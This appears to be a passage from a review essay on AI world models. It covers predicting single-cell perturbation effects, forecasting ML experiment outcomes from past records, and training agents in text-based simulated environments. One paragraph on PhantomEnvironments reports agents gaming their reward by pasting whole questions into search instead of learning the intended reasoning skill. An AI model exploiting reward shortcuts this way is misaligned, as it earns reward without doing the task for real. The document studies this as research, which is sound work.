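Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested how well models predicted the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in the training data. The large models did not consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a method that always predicted the average response. The most accurate approach was a linear model first trained on the effects of genetic changes in another type of cell. Training on large atlases of unaltered cells helped only slightly. In these tests, data from interventions on genes were more useful for predicting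 the effects of new changes than observations of unaltered cells.

Other researchers have also found that simple methods are hard to beat. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) developed a simple method at the drug company Pfizer and report that it outperformed leading deep-learning systems (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). In *Systema*, a comparison on ten data sets, simple averages did about as well as three established systems.

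A larger comparison, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. Its conclusions depend heavily on how researchers measure success. For most data sets, predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation above 0.95. But many genetic changes have little effect, so a model can score well on this measure by predicting no change. When the team looked at which genes responded, PerturbNet did best for both unfamiliar genes and combinations. No method consistently transferred its predictions to new types of cell.

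*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) similarly found that the models it tested could reproduce a cell's overall pattern of gene activity but were much worse at predicting how that pattern would change, especially in a data set that covered genes across the whole genome.

The large models do better on some other measures. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. A drug developer, for example, may know what change in a cell would treat a disease and need to find the gene that causes that change. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) notes that three systems designed to predict the effects of genetic changes did little better than chance at identifying causes in unfamiliar cells.

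These results are much weaker than AlphaFold's, even though the models learned from millions of cells. One likely reason is that many of the cells in a data set can have received the same intervention, or none at all. Among the genetic data sets that Li and colleagues used, the one with the most genetic changes has only about 2,400, recorded in nearly 250,000 cells of a single type. AlphaFold had about 170,000 measured structures, each an example of what it had to predict. Genes can also have different effects in different types of cell, so a large set of records from one type may be a poor guide to another.

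### Training models on published research

Models might learn to make better predictions if developers gave them more practice with biological research. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check a prediction about a machine-learning experiment by running the experiment, but checking a prediction in biology requires results that a laboratory has already measured.

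*BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn about 78,000 research articles into 345,000 questions with checkable answers, most of them multiple choice. It also tried to match the questions to the topics biologists currently study. Computational biology accounts for 45% of the recent biology papers it examined but less than 1% of the biology questions in a collection based on textbooks. Botany accounts for 16% of that collection's questions but only 0.6% of the papers.

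The researchers used these questions to train a small model by reinforcement learning, and it scored 9.12% higher on biology benchmarks than the original model. This suggests that published research can provide useful practice. It doesn't show that the model would predict new experiments better, because someone who understands established biology can answer many questions about a paper. A more direct test would have the model rank unpublished experiments before and after training.

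Extra training can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar problems. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on problems involving genes, cells and proteins. One task was to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease through a pathway, a series of molecular interactions. As one model was trained on the same worked examples repeatedly, its accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% to 90%. On unfamiliar pathways, its accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes through the examples, then fell back to about 68% after 32.

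Reinforcement learning partly reversed this loss, raising accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about five percentage points. In a separate test on proteins, Fesser and colleagues found that adding new examples was more reliable than repeating old ones, although the benefit soon leveled off. Training longer on the same records therefore can't make up for a shortage of varied ones when a model has to predict unfamiliar experiments.

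## Whether records of past AI experiments can replace new ones

Tu and colleagues barred agents from using the results of similar experiments, so their benchmark couldn't measure how much those results would have helped. Researchers can test this with experiments on AI systems. A researcher edits a training program, runs it and gets a score, and the computer logs the exact code, settings and result. It also logs failures, which battery researchers often neglect to record. With records this complete, AI research should be the field where old records are most likely to replace new experiments.

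AI developers would also gain a lot, because an AI agent can propose dozens of changes to a training program in minutes, but testing each one may occupy expensive chips for hours or longer.

### How a research world model works

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a language model can predict which changes are worth running. A research world model is a world model in which the action is a change to an AI experiment. The team, led from Amazon, mostly used Claude Opus 5 without any extra training. The procedure has five steps:

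1. The researchers describe the setup, including the model, its training data, the computing budget and the current score.
2. They add the proposed change, written as edited code or new settings.
3. They supply records of past experiments, each with its own setup, change and measured gain.
4. The language model predicts the gain from the proposed change, without tools or web search.
5. After repeating this for every proposal, the researchers run only the changes with the highest predictions. The results become new records.

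The team ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which took 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. In six settings they trained small language models from scratch. In the others they improved existing models at mathematics or coding, or made a model generate text faster. They then hid some of the results and asked Claude to rank those changes by gain. In five settings, they compared its rankings with and without records of other changes in the same setting:

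| Setting | Past records | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Improving a model at mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Improving a model at coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up text generation | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774. Even the 34 coding records helped, though less than the larger sets did.

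Predicting results with records from a different setting is harder, because a change that helps one model may hurt another. For each of five small language models, Wang and colleagues gave Claude 244 records from the other four and removed any that closely resembled the changes it had to rank. The average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. The improvement was clear for three of the models but small enough to be due to chance for the other two.

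These rankings led to better choices. When Claude picked three changes out of sixteen, records from the same setting reduced the gap between its best pick and the best available change by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. In a simulation of a longer project, with eight rounds and three picks per round, starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

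Predictions are cheap compared with experiments. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring sixteen changes costs about $6.30, while running a typical one costs about $127. Running all sixteen would therefore cost about $2,030, while scoring them and running three would cost about $390. The records are much more expensive, since all 2,653 experiments would have cost roughly $516,000 at the same hourly price. A developer that has already run thousands of experiments for other reasons has such records at no extra cost, but a newcomer would have to pay for them.

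### When similar cases mislead

Wang and colleagues also gave the records to two simple statistical methods. One looks up the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain. Within a single setting, it usually ranked changes better than Claude did without records. With records from other settings, its average correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.63 for Claude without records.

The simple method made one of its mistakes on a proposal to use a variant of Muon in a small model called Nanochat. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings, so the method predicted a gain of 0.018 on the team's measure. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, so the proposal could only replace one version of Muon with another, and the score got worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records,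 had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

The simple method matched changes by their descriptions but ignored what each one replaced. A battery maker could make the same mistake by copying an additive that helped in other cells into an electrolyte that already contains something similar. The AI example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a better reasoner can get more out of the same records. It also shows that general knowledge can sometimes be more useful than records, since Claude came within 0.001 of the right answer without seeing any records.

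### More thinking or more records

The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from a test on one of the small language models, in which Wang and colleagues varied how long Claude Opus 5 reasoned before each prediction. Without records, its correlation rose from 0.609 at the lowest setting to 0.648 at the highest. With 320 records, it reached 0.892 at the lowest setting.

More reasoning thus added 0.04, while records added 0.28. This fits Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", which was that thought can't supply missing data. It is also some evidence against the expectation that an AI can skip experiments by thinking for longer. But the 320 experiments behind the records took about 5,700 chip-hours, estimated from that setting's average per experiment.

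A model's ability is a separate factor from its reasoning time. The team tried thirteen language models on the same task. Without records, their correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621, so the choice of model made a bigger difference than the records did for Claude. With records, the correlations ranged from 0.638 to 0.896, so even the weakest model with records beat the strongest one without them. These are all current models, and a future one might know enough about AI training to do without the 320 records, although much of that knowledge would presumably come from other people's published experiments.

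Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, reached a similar result with a different task. They collected 682 real training runs, showed language models the first 20% of each run along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the training curve. This is easier than predicting from a proposal alone, because the model can see how the run is going. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, chosen from a collection of 1,726, cut its error by 39%. The benefit depended on the collection's coverage, and with only 17 past runs to choose from, the reduction was about 10% and could have been chance.

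Zhao and colleagues then let two models work as agents that could take up to twenty steps, run code and, in some tests, search for papers. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. Claude Opus 5 improved a little on one kind of run, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve. A specialized numerical program did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when both had the same related runs, which suggests the records mattered more than the reasoning applied to them.

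Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports reasoning. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the part of the run that forecasters could see, so the early curves contained no trace of it. From a written description, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which model would end up better in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the model in the lead was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would worsen the final score by 0.098, and the actual figure was 0.116. The change stopped part of the model from learning, so the direction of the effect was fairly easy to guess, but predicting its size so closely is more impressive.

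### What a prediction is worth without records

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied predictions for new tasks with no past experiments to consult. They took eight old competitions from the data-science website Kaggle, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares, and started each with a mediocre solution. Three AI models then proposed and tested changes. Half the time the models were told to improve the score, and the other half to worsen it with a plausible idea.

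This produced 288 ideas, and the researchers analyzed 269 of them. Five models read each idea and its code and predicted the new score. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in the actual scores that a straight-line relationship with the predicted scores accounts for. It ranges from 0, when there is no such relationship, to 1, when the relationship is exact. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest *R*², at 0.49. GPT-6 Astra had 0.38, and Kimi K3 had the lowest, at 0.13.

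Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger limits on the starting values of part of the model and expected them to lower the score. Claude also predicted a large drop, but the score rose substantially.

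In this study, raising Claude's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49, which corresponds to a rise in ordinary correlation from about 0.59 to 0.70. This gain is larger than the one Wang and colleagues found from more reasoning, but much smaller than the one they got from records. More reasoning hardly helped the two weakest models.

Bansal and colleagues give a rule for how much such accuracy helps someone who can test only one idea. If the predictions and the real gains both follow bell curves, the idea with the highest prediction achieves on average √*R*² of the best idea's gain, where both gains are measured relative to the average idea.

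The rule follows from the meaning of correlation. If *r* is the correlation between predictions and results, then *r* = √*R*². An idea whose prediction is *z* standard deviations above average will, on average, have a real gain *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. Among 100 ideas, the highest prediction is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and so is the highest real gain. For Claude Opus 5.5, *r* is √0.49, or 0.7, so the real gain from its top choice should be about 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 standard deviations above average, which is 70% of what the best idea would deliver. For Kimi K3, the figure is 36%.

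The 70 percent figure can overstate the benefit because it is measured from the average idea. Suppose the average idea makes the program worse by one standard deviation. The best of the 100 then improves the program by 1.5 standard deviations, and Claude's choice improves it by 0.75, half as much. The figure is also an average over many choices. At this accuracy, the real gain from a chosen idea still varies around its expected value by about 0.7 standard deviations, so some choices will do much worse than expected. Running the top five ideas instead of one would catch many of these failures.

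The bell-curve assumption may also fail for the largest gains, since most of the 269 ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot. If those gains come from ideas unlike anything in the model's experience, the top-ranked idea could deliver much less than 70% of the best idea's gain.

When an idea had a large effect, all five models predicted a smaller one. For an idea that improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Predicting something closer to the middle is sensible when a forecaster is unsure, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as underestimating large effects. Based on their figures, Claude's predictions even seem slightly too extreme, since the real changes averaged only about 80% of the predicted ones. Scaling up its predictions would therefore make them less accurate, and wouldn't change which idea ranked first.

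The study's limits could hide some of the models' ability. The study ran each idea only once, so part of each measured change is luck, which no forecaster could have predicted. The tasks were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

### Training a model on past results

Developers can also train a model on old results instead of showing it a selection each time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt, in which models had to predict which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had worked better. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, roughly the same as guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool that searched earlier papers, it got 77% right on 1,585 newer pairs.

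The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to about 54%. Both models were trained on the same 6,000 pairs, so the difference must come from how well each could use them or from what it had learned earlier. A better model can learn more from the same records, which complicates the comparison between records and reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers. On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five specialists got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is uncertain. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published research.

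*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far more records to train a small model: 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks, together with each program's printed output. More than half of the programs had crashed, so the model could learn from failures as well as successes. It predicts the error messages, training log and final score of a new program.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the small model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that had no such training. But on three tasks that the researchers had left out of training, the small model's accuracy was only 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best competing model. Much of its advantage therefore came from training on the particular tasks, so it has the same coverage problem as the weather and cell models.

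Unlike the models in the laboratory tests by Sehwag and colleagues, this one gave a useful indication of when to trust it, because its predictions were right more often when it reported high confidence. Ko and colleagues therefore had an agent accept high-confidence predictions without running the programs, and run most of the programs with low-confidence predictions. The agent also ran any program predicted to set a new best score, because the final entry needed a real result. This cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40%, with about the same final performance.

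Some outcomes remained hard to predict. The model spotted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code, but it did worst on programs that ran out of time, because predicting a timeout requires estimating how long the training will take. Missing a timeout also wastes the most time, because the agent waits until the limit and gets no result.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains research agents on predicted scores, which makes any consistent error in the predictions more dangerous.

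### From small models to frontier training runs

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by commercial standards. Wang and colleagues tested transfer on models with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their largest model had 7 billion. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best commercial systems need tens of thousands of chips to train, and that developers can afford to train a model of that size only once. Records are therefore scarcest for the largest models, where replacing experiments would be most valuable.

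Developers already deal with this by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to larger ones. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. Such forecasts work best for a model's average error at predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. They often fail when something besides model size changes, such as the mix of training data. Small models also can't reveal an ability that appears only in large ones. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models can't establish by themselves whether their results carry over, so someone has to check at a larger scale.

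Small experiments can mislead researchers who are choosing training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare how small and large models ranked the same datasets. With the usual settings, the rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75. They agreed much better when the small models learned in much smaller steps. A well-designed small test can therefore replace some larger ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but it took many runs to discover this.

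An AI that predicts the results of small experiments adds its own errors to those of the experiments. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.77 with the small-model results, which correlate at 0.75 with the large-model results. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so the AI's predictions correlate at only about 0.58 with the large-model results. By the square-root rule, its top choice would then deliver about 58% of the best idea's gain instead of 77%. This is only an illustration, because the two correlations come from different kinds of change.

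The effect of a single change, such as switching to the Muon optimizer, can be uncertain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists earlier comparisons in which Muon made training 1.1 to 3 times as efficient as AdamW, the standard optimizer, did. Some of the highest figures came from unusual setups or comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites findings that the advantage of optimizers like Muon can disappear if developers adjust other settings wrongly as models grow. An AI reading these records would learn that Muon often helps, but it would have trouble predicting how much Muon would help a new large model.

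In this case, the benefit held at a larger scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA, reports that Muon consistently beat AdamW in models with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of words and word fragments. Choosing Muon based on the small-scale records would have been right, but it took large experiments to confirm that.

The opposite mistake may be more serious. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most important improvements in AI look modest in small models and show their full benefit only in large ones. An AI that learned from thousands of small experiments would consistently undervalue such improvements, and more small experiments wouldn't correct that bias. The AI would need either records from large models or a good enough understanding of why an improvement's benefit grows with model size.

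A developer can still save compute after a large run has begun by watching its early progress. In a replay of ten groups of small pretraining runs, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the first 20% of every run and choose one run per group to finish. The chosen runs came very close to the best in each group, and this approach used about two-thirds less compute than finishing every run. For reinforcement learning runs, however, relying on the model's forecasts was no better than continuing whichever run was ahead.

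Forecasters were also poor at predicting that a run was about to fail. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Every forecaster caught fewer than half of the failures in advance. The only alarm that caught at least half tracked a measurement the researchers had already used to label many of the runs as failures.

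## Whether agents can learn in text-based simulated environments

Besides helping researchers choose which experiments to run, a world model can give an AI agent a place to practise. Engineers already train robot hands and self-driving cars in simulators built on the laws of motion. In a text-based environment, an agent could in principle practise anything someone can describe, including laboratory work. This practice is useful only if the agent then performs better in the real setting.

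### Who decides what happens

Some text-based environments follow fixed rules. In a game set in a house, one rule might be that the agent can't see what's in a drawer until it opens the drawer. A program can check whether the agent succeeded, but people have to write every rule, and the world contains only what they thought to include.

A language model can also write an environment's rules as a program, as in some environments surveyed by Li and colleagues. This is cheaper than having people build every environment, but any mistake in the program becomes part of how the environment works, and an agent that practises there may learn to rely on it.

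Other environments have no written rules, and a language model generates each response from what has happened so far. The model can respond to actions that nobody planned for, but it may also contradict an earlier response, for example by describing objects in a drawer that was empty two steps ago. Its errors include noise, because its response to the same action can vary, and bias, because some of what it learned about the world is wrong.

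### A training loop with invented responses

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, built a system called Simia, in which a language model invents every response. They wanted to train agents for office work and customer service without setting up the software that such agents use. Reinforcement learning in Simia works like this:

1. A small language model, the agent, receives a task, such as scheduling a meeting.
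2. The agent chooses an action, usually a command to one of its tools.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the simulator. It reads descriptions of the tools, one example of a past task and everything that has happened so far, then writes the reply that the tool might have given.
4. The agent reads the reply and acts again, for up to 40 rounds.
5. At the end, o4-mini judges whether the agent completed the task and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
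6. The training program compares 16 attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

In one example, the agent asked for a customer's details. The simulator had no record of them, so it made up plausible ones, such as a street address and a date of birth.

The comparison at the end usually subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If the simulator passes an attempt that should have failed, the agent learns to repeat whatever it did wrong.

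The team tested the method on OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and email. They took a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned from simulated examples, and gave it more practice with either the real software or the simulator. Both versions then did new tasks in the real software:

| Tasks that need | Before practice | After real practice | After simulated practice |
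|---|---|---|---|
| Two applications | 57.8% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| Three applications | 27.3% | 28.6% | 34.5% |

Practice in the simulator worked better than practice in the real applications, apparently because the simulator gave more helpful feedback. The applications returned short, fixed error messages. The simulator's messages described what had gone wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct itself and earn the reward. Agents can therefore learn more from a simulator that doesn't match the real software than from one that does.

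This helpfulness also limits what the result proves. The simulator, o4-mini, could complete 86.3% of the two-application tasks and 70.9% of the three-application tasks itself, so the agent may have learned mainly from a stronger model's hints. The simulator also worked from examples of completed tasks. Simia therefore shows only that an agent can train without the real software when information about how that software behaves is available. A language model could not give an agent such hints about an electrolyte whose behavior nobody knows.

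### How simulated worlds drift

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a language model can imitate each of five text environments. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes these environments in plain terms. One involves household tasks, such as cooling a cup and putting it in a coffee machine. The others are a simulated science laboratory, a puzzle game, an online shop and a collection of software tools.

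The researchers recorded tens of thousands of attempts by GPT-4o in each of the first four, and used 160,000 existing records for the tools. They then trained small language models to predict each response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. For comparison, they showed larger models three examples without further training.

They also had seven AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Dividing the success rate of the replays by the agents' normal success rate gives a consistency ratio, which is 1 if the simulator is as good a guide as the real environment:

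| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model after training | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science laboratory | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Puzzle game | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools | 0% | 48.9% | one step only |

The puzzle game scores low on exact matches because there are many ways to describe the same room, but its consistency ratio is high because agents can still use a description worded differently from the original.

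Small errors can add up over a long task. If each response has a 79% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of ten correct responses in a row is about 10%. At 99.9%, it is about 99%. Many errors are harmless, such as giving the wrong color for a product the agent was never going to buy. But the simulator also has to predict which products a search will return, and an agent can't buy a product that exists only in the simulation. GPT-4o completed 29% of the shopping tasks in the real environment, but only 17% when it planned its actions in the simulated one.

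A little real information corrected most of this drift. The simulator had learned how shopping works but had no data on what was in stock. When the simulation started with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

The simulator was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one in its training records. In the science laboratory, a simulator trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o had a consistency ratio of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which made choices that GPT-4o seldom made. Training on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents raised that ratio to 0.81, although it lowered Claude's from 0.87 to 0.75. An agent starting reinforcement learning tries many unusual actions, so a simulator built from experts' records may be least reliable at that stage.

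These simulators provided useful practice. In the science laboratory, agents trained on 1,000 successful attempts from the simulator did as well as agents trained on 1,000 from the original environment, and agents trained on both sets did better still. But building the simulators took many recorded attempts in the original environments. Accuracy in the household, laboratory and puzzle environments leveled off after about 20,000 attempts, while accuracy with the software tools was still improving at 160,000. Text games can easily produce that many records, but few real laboratories could. The science laboratory in this study is also a computer program, so the 98.6% measures only how well one simulator can imitate another.

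Invented details do more harm when an agent has to act on one particular system. An agent can learn how to process refunds by practising on invented customers, but it needs real records to find out whether a particular customer is owed one. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that worked through plans in a simulation before carrying one out. It compared Simia's method with a simulator that could look things up in the real system but not change it. On customer-service tasks for an online store, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator and one plan per task, the success rate was 9.65% with Simia's method and 66.67% with lookups. Across all the paper's tests, lookups raised success by an average of 40 percentage points.

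The same study explains why copying some of the real information into the simulator beforehand isn't enough. A customer's record may show which account to check, the account may show which policy applies, and the policy may point to an exception. If each of three steps has ten possibilities, a simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most four reads, while one that must choose everything in advance may need to cover most of the 1,000 possible paths. A research project has the same difficulty when each result determines what to test next.

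### Why a skill can transfer when facts can't

False facts are less of a problem if the agent is learning how to find facts. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tests this in entirely fictional worlds. A program invents a population, connects people through family and friendship, and writes an article about each person from a template. It then generates questions that chain up to seven of these relationships, such as one about the sister of the friend of Alice's parent, and works out the answers by logic. No language model is involved, so the agent never gets a reward based on a model's mistaken judgment.

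The agent sees only the question. It writes a search, receives three articles, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. The team trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions, then tested them on six sets of harder search questions, most of them about the real world and based on Wikipedia. All four models improved on all six sets. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 25.5 to 48.4 out of 100.

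The skill transfers because it is a procedure that works with any names. To answer the question about Alice, the agent looks up her parent, puts that name into the next search, and continues along the chain. It can find the birthplace of a film's director in the same way. The fact that Alice's mother is Carol is true only in one invented world, so remembering it doesn't help elsewhere. The skill is useful only if the real task has a similar structure and the agent can get the real facts when it needs them. Here a search engine provides those facts, but in a laboratory many of them would have to come from experiments.

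Two further tests suggest that the agents had learned a procedure. In the first, they did equally well in a new fictional world of the same size that shared no facts with the old one. The second had two versions with matching questions, one about real things and the other with invented names. Before training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 8 points higher on the real version, partly because it had memorized some of the answers. Training on real Wikipedia questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the fictional world closed it.

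Training on real data still worked better where the facts were familiar. On three older tests based on the same edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 after training on real data and 52.2 after training on fictional data. On three newer tests, it did better after training on fictional data.

Practice can also teach the wrong skill. In one version of the fictional world, many questions described people by details such as their hobbies. Some details were so rare that an agent could find the right article by pasting the whole question into the search. The rewards were correct, but agents could earn them this way without breaking questions into steps, which was the skill the researchers wanted. The agents learned to paste in whole questions and stopped using that skill, which hurt their performance on real questions.

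The models had also been trained on a large amount of real text before this training, so they didn't learn language or general knowledge from the fictional articles. The real tests used prepared collections of articles instead of the open web, although merging all six lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter model's average score only from 48.4 to 46.5.

A battery maker could similarly train an agent on invented chemistry. The agent might learn to change one ingredient at a time, repeat a surprising measurement and run tests for which two explanations predict different results. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned something like this from records of another program's experiments. The battery maker's agent would not know whether additive 37 works when it started in the laboratory, but it might find out with fewer tests.

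### Bias, noise and real runs

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) worked out how a simulator's errors affect what an agent learns. They trained agents on data-science competitions, in which each solution is a program that has to run on its own before it gets a score. Agents can write many solutions at once by sharing chips, but every run needs separate computing time, so the runs soon become the main cost. Their method, World Model RL, has a language model read the solution and predict its score. They write this prediction as

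predicted score = true score + bias + noise.

Only the noise averages out. Suppose an agent can solve a problem by method X or method Y, and the simulator overrates Y:

| Method | True score | Bias | Average predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |

The agent will learn to use Y, and further practice will only make it use Y more often. The simulator's bias misleads the agent when it raises the scores of some attempts more than others. If the simulator overrated both methods by 0.20, the error would do no harm, because training compares each attempt with the group's average.

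Yang and colleagues also derived a limit on the gap between the best possible average score and the agent's average score after *T* updates. Under their assumptions,

gap ≤ (1 − *γμ*/4)^*T* × Δ₀ + O(*M*²*B*²) + O(*γV*).

Here Δ₀ is the gap at the start, *γ* is the size of each update and *μ* is how strongly training pulls the agent toward the best score. *M* is the limit on how much any one attempt can influence an update. *B* is the largest bias, and *V* is the variance of the updates, which grows with the simulator's noise. The O means the formula leaves out constant factors.

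The first term shrinks as training continues. If *γμ*/4 is 0.01, less than 1% of the starting gap remains after 500 updates. Smaller updates reduce the last term, so training longer with smaller updates can overcome noise. The bias term does not depend on *T* or *γ*, so these changes cannot reduce it. Halving the largest bias cuts this term to a quarter, so improving a poor simulator helps more than training longer in it.

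The formula gives an upper limit, so an agent may do better than it suggests, as the case of equal bias shows. It also assumes that training always has a clear direction to follow until the agent reaches the best score. This may not hold for large neural networks, so the team's experiments are important.

Their remedy is to actually run a small share of the solutions. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task. For about 10% of these groups, which the team calls anchors, the solutions get both a predicted score and a real one. The training program uses the anchors in two ways.

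The program first corrects the scale of the predictions. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 usually get 0.6, it counts later predictions of 0.8 as 0.6. It updates this correction as more real scores arrive. The correction can stretch or squeeze the scale but can't reverse the order of two predictions, so it would never put method Y below method X. The team proves that the bias term fades as training continues, but only under further conditions.

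The program also gives real scores more influence than predicted ones. The weight of an anchor group, compared with 1 for any other group, is

weight = 1 + current squared error ÷ squared error at the end of the warm-up.

The squared error measures how far the corrected predictions are from the real scores. As it grows, so does the weight on groups with real scores, so training relies more on real results when the simulator gets worse. The weight is 2 when the warm-up ends, which gives the 10% of groups with real scores about 18% of the influence on each update. If the squared error later grows tenfold, the weight rises to 11 and their share to about 55%.

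The team tested agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on competitions that they hadn't trained on. The scores show the average percentage of entrants on the original leaderboards that the agent beat. These are the results for the larger agent:

| Source of rewards | GPU-hours | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
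| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and 10% real, uncorrected | not given | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and 10% real, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The agent learned a good deal from predictions alone, but less than it did from real runs. Adding real scores without the corrections helped only slightly. With the corrections, the agent did a little better than when it trained on real runs throughout, and used 3.4 times less computing. The smaller agent also did slightly better, using 3.1 times less.

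Simia used a stronger model as the simulator, whereas this method used the same model that the agent had started from, so the agent wasn't just learning from a stronger model. The method also improved a simulated robot arm's success rate to 41.2%, from 38.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the arm was simulated, its "real" results came from a more trustworthy simulator rather than a physical robot.

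Anchors work best when real results arrive quickly. A data-science program can often produce a result the same day, while a battery life test may take three months. Training with 100 updates would take 25 years if each update had to wait for new life tests, even though the laboratory built only a tenth as many cells. The battery maker could use shorter tests or make many updates between results, but bias could then mislead the agent for longer.

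### Practice in simulated laboratories

Scientific simulators could give agents practice that is closer to laboratory work. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a system for building simulated chemical worlds from parts such as reactions, heating, distillation and measuring instruments. An agent can see the available operations and the instrument readings, but not the laws that produce the results. To see what difference a hidden law makes, researchers can change only that law and replay exactly the same actions, repeating the experiment more precisely than any physical laboratory can.

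This could help solve a problem that PhantomEnvironments exposed, because researchers can vary the laws so that an agent cannot succeed by remembering one world. So far, Qiu and colleagues have mainly tested the software. They checked 52 new combinations of parts and had one agent complete a full experiment in one of them. They did not compare agents or test whether practice in these worlds helps in a physical laboratory, and they call both outside the scope of their work.

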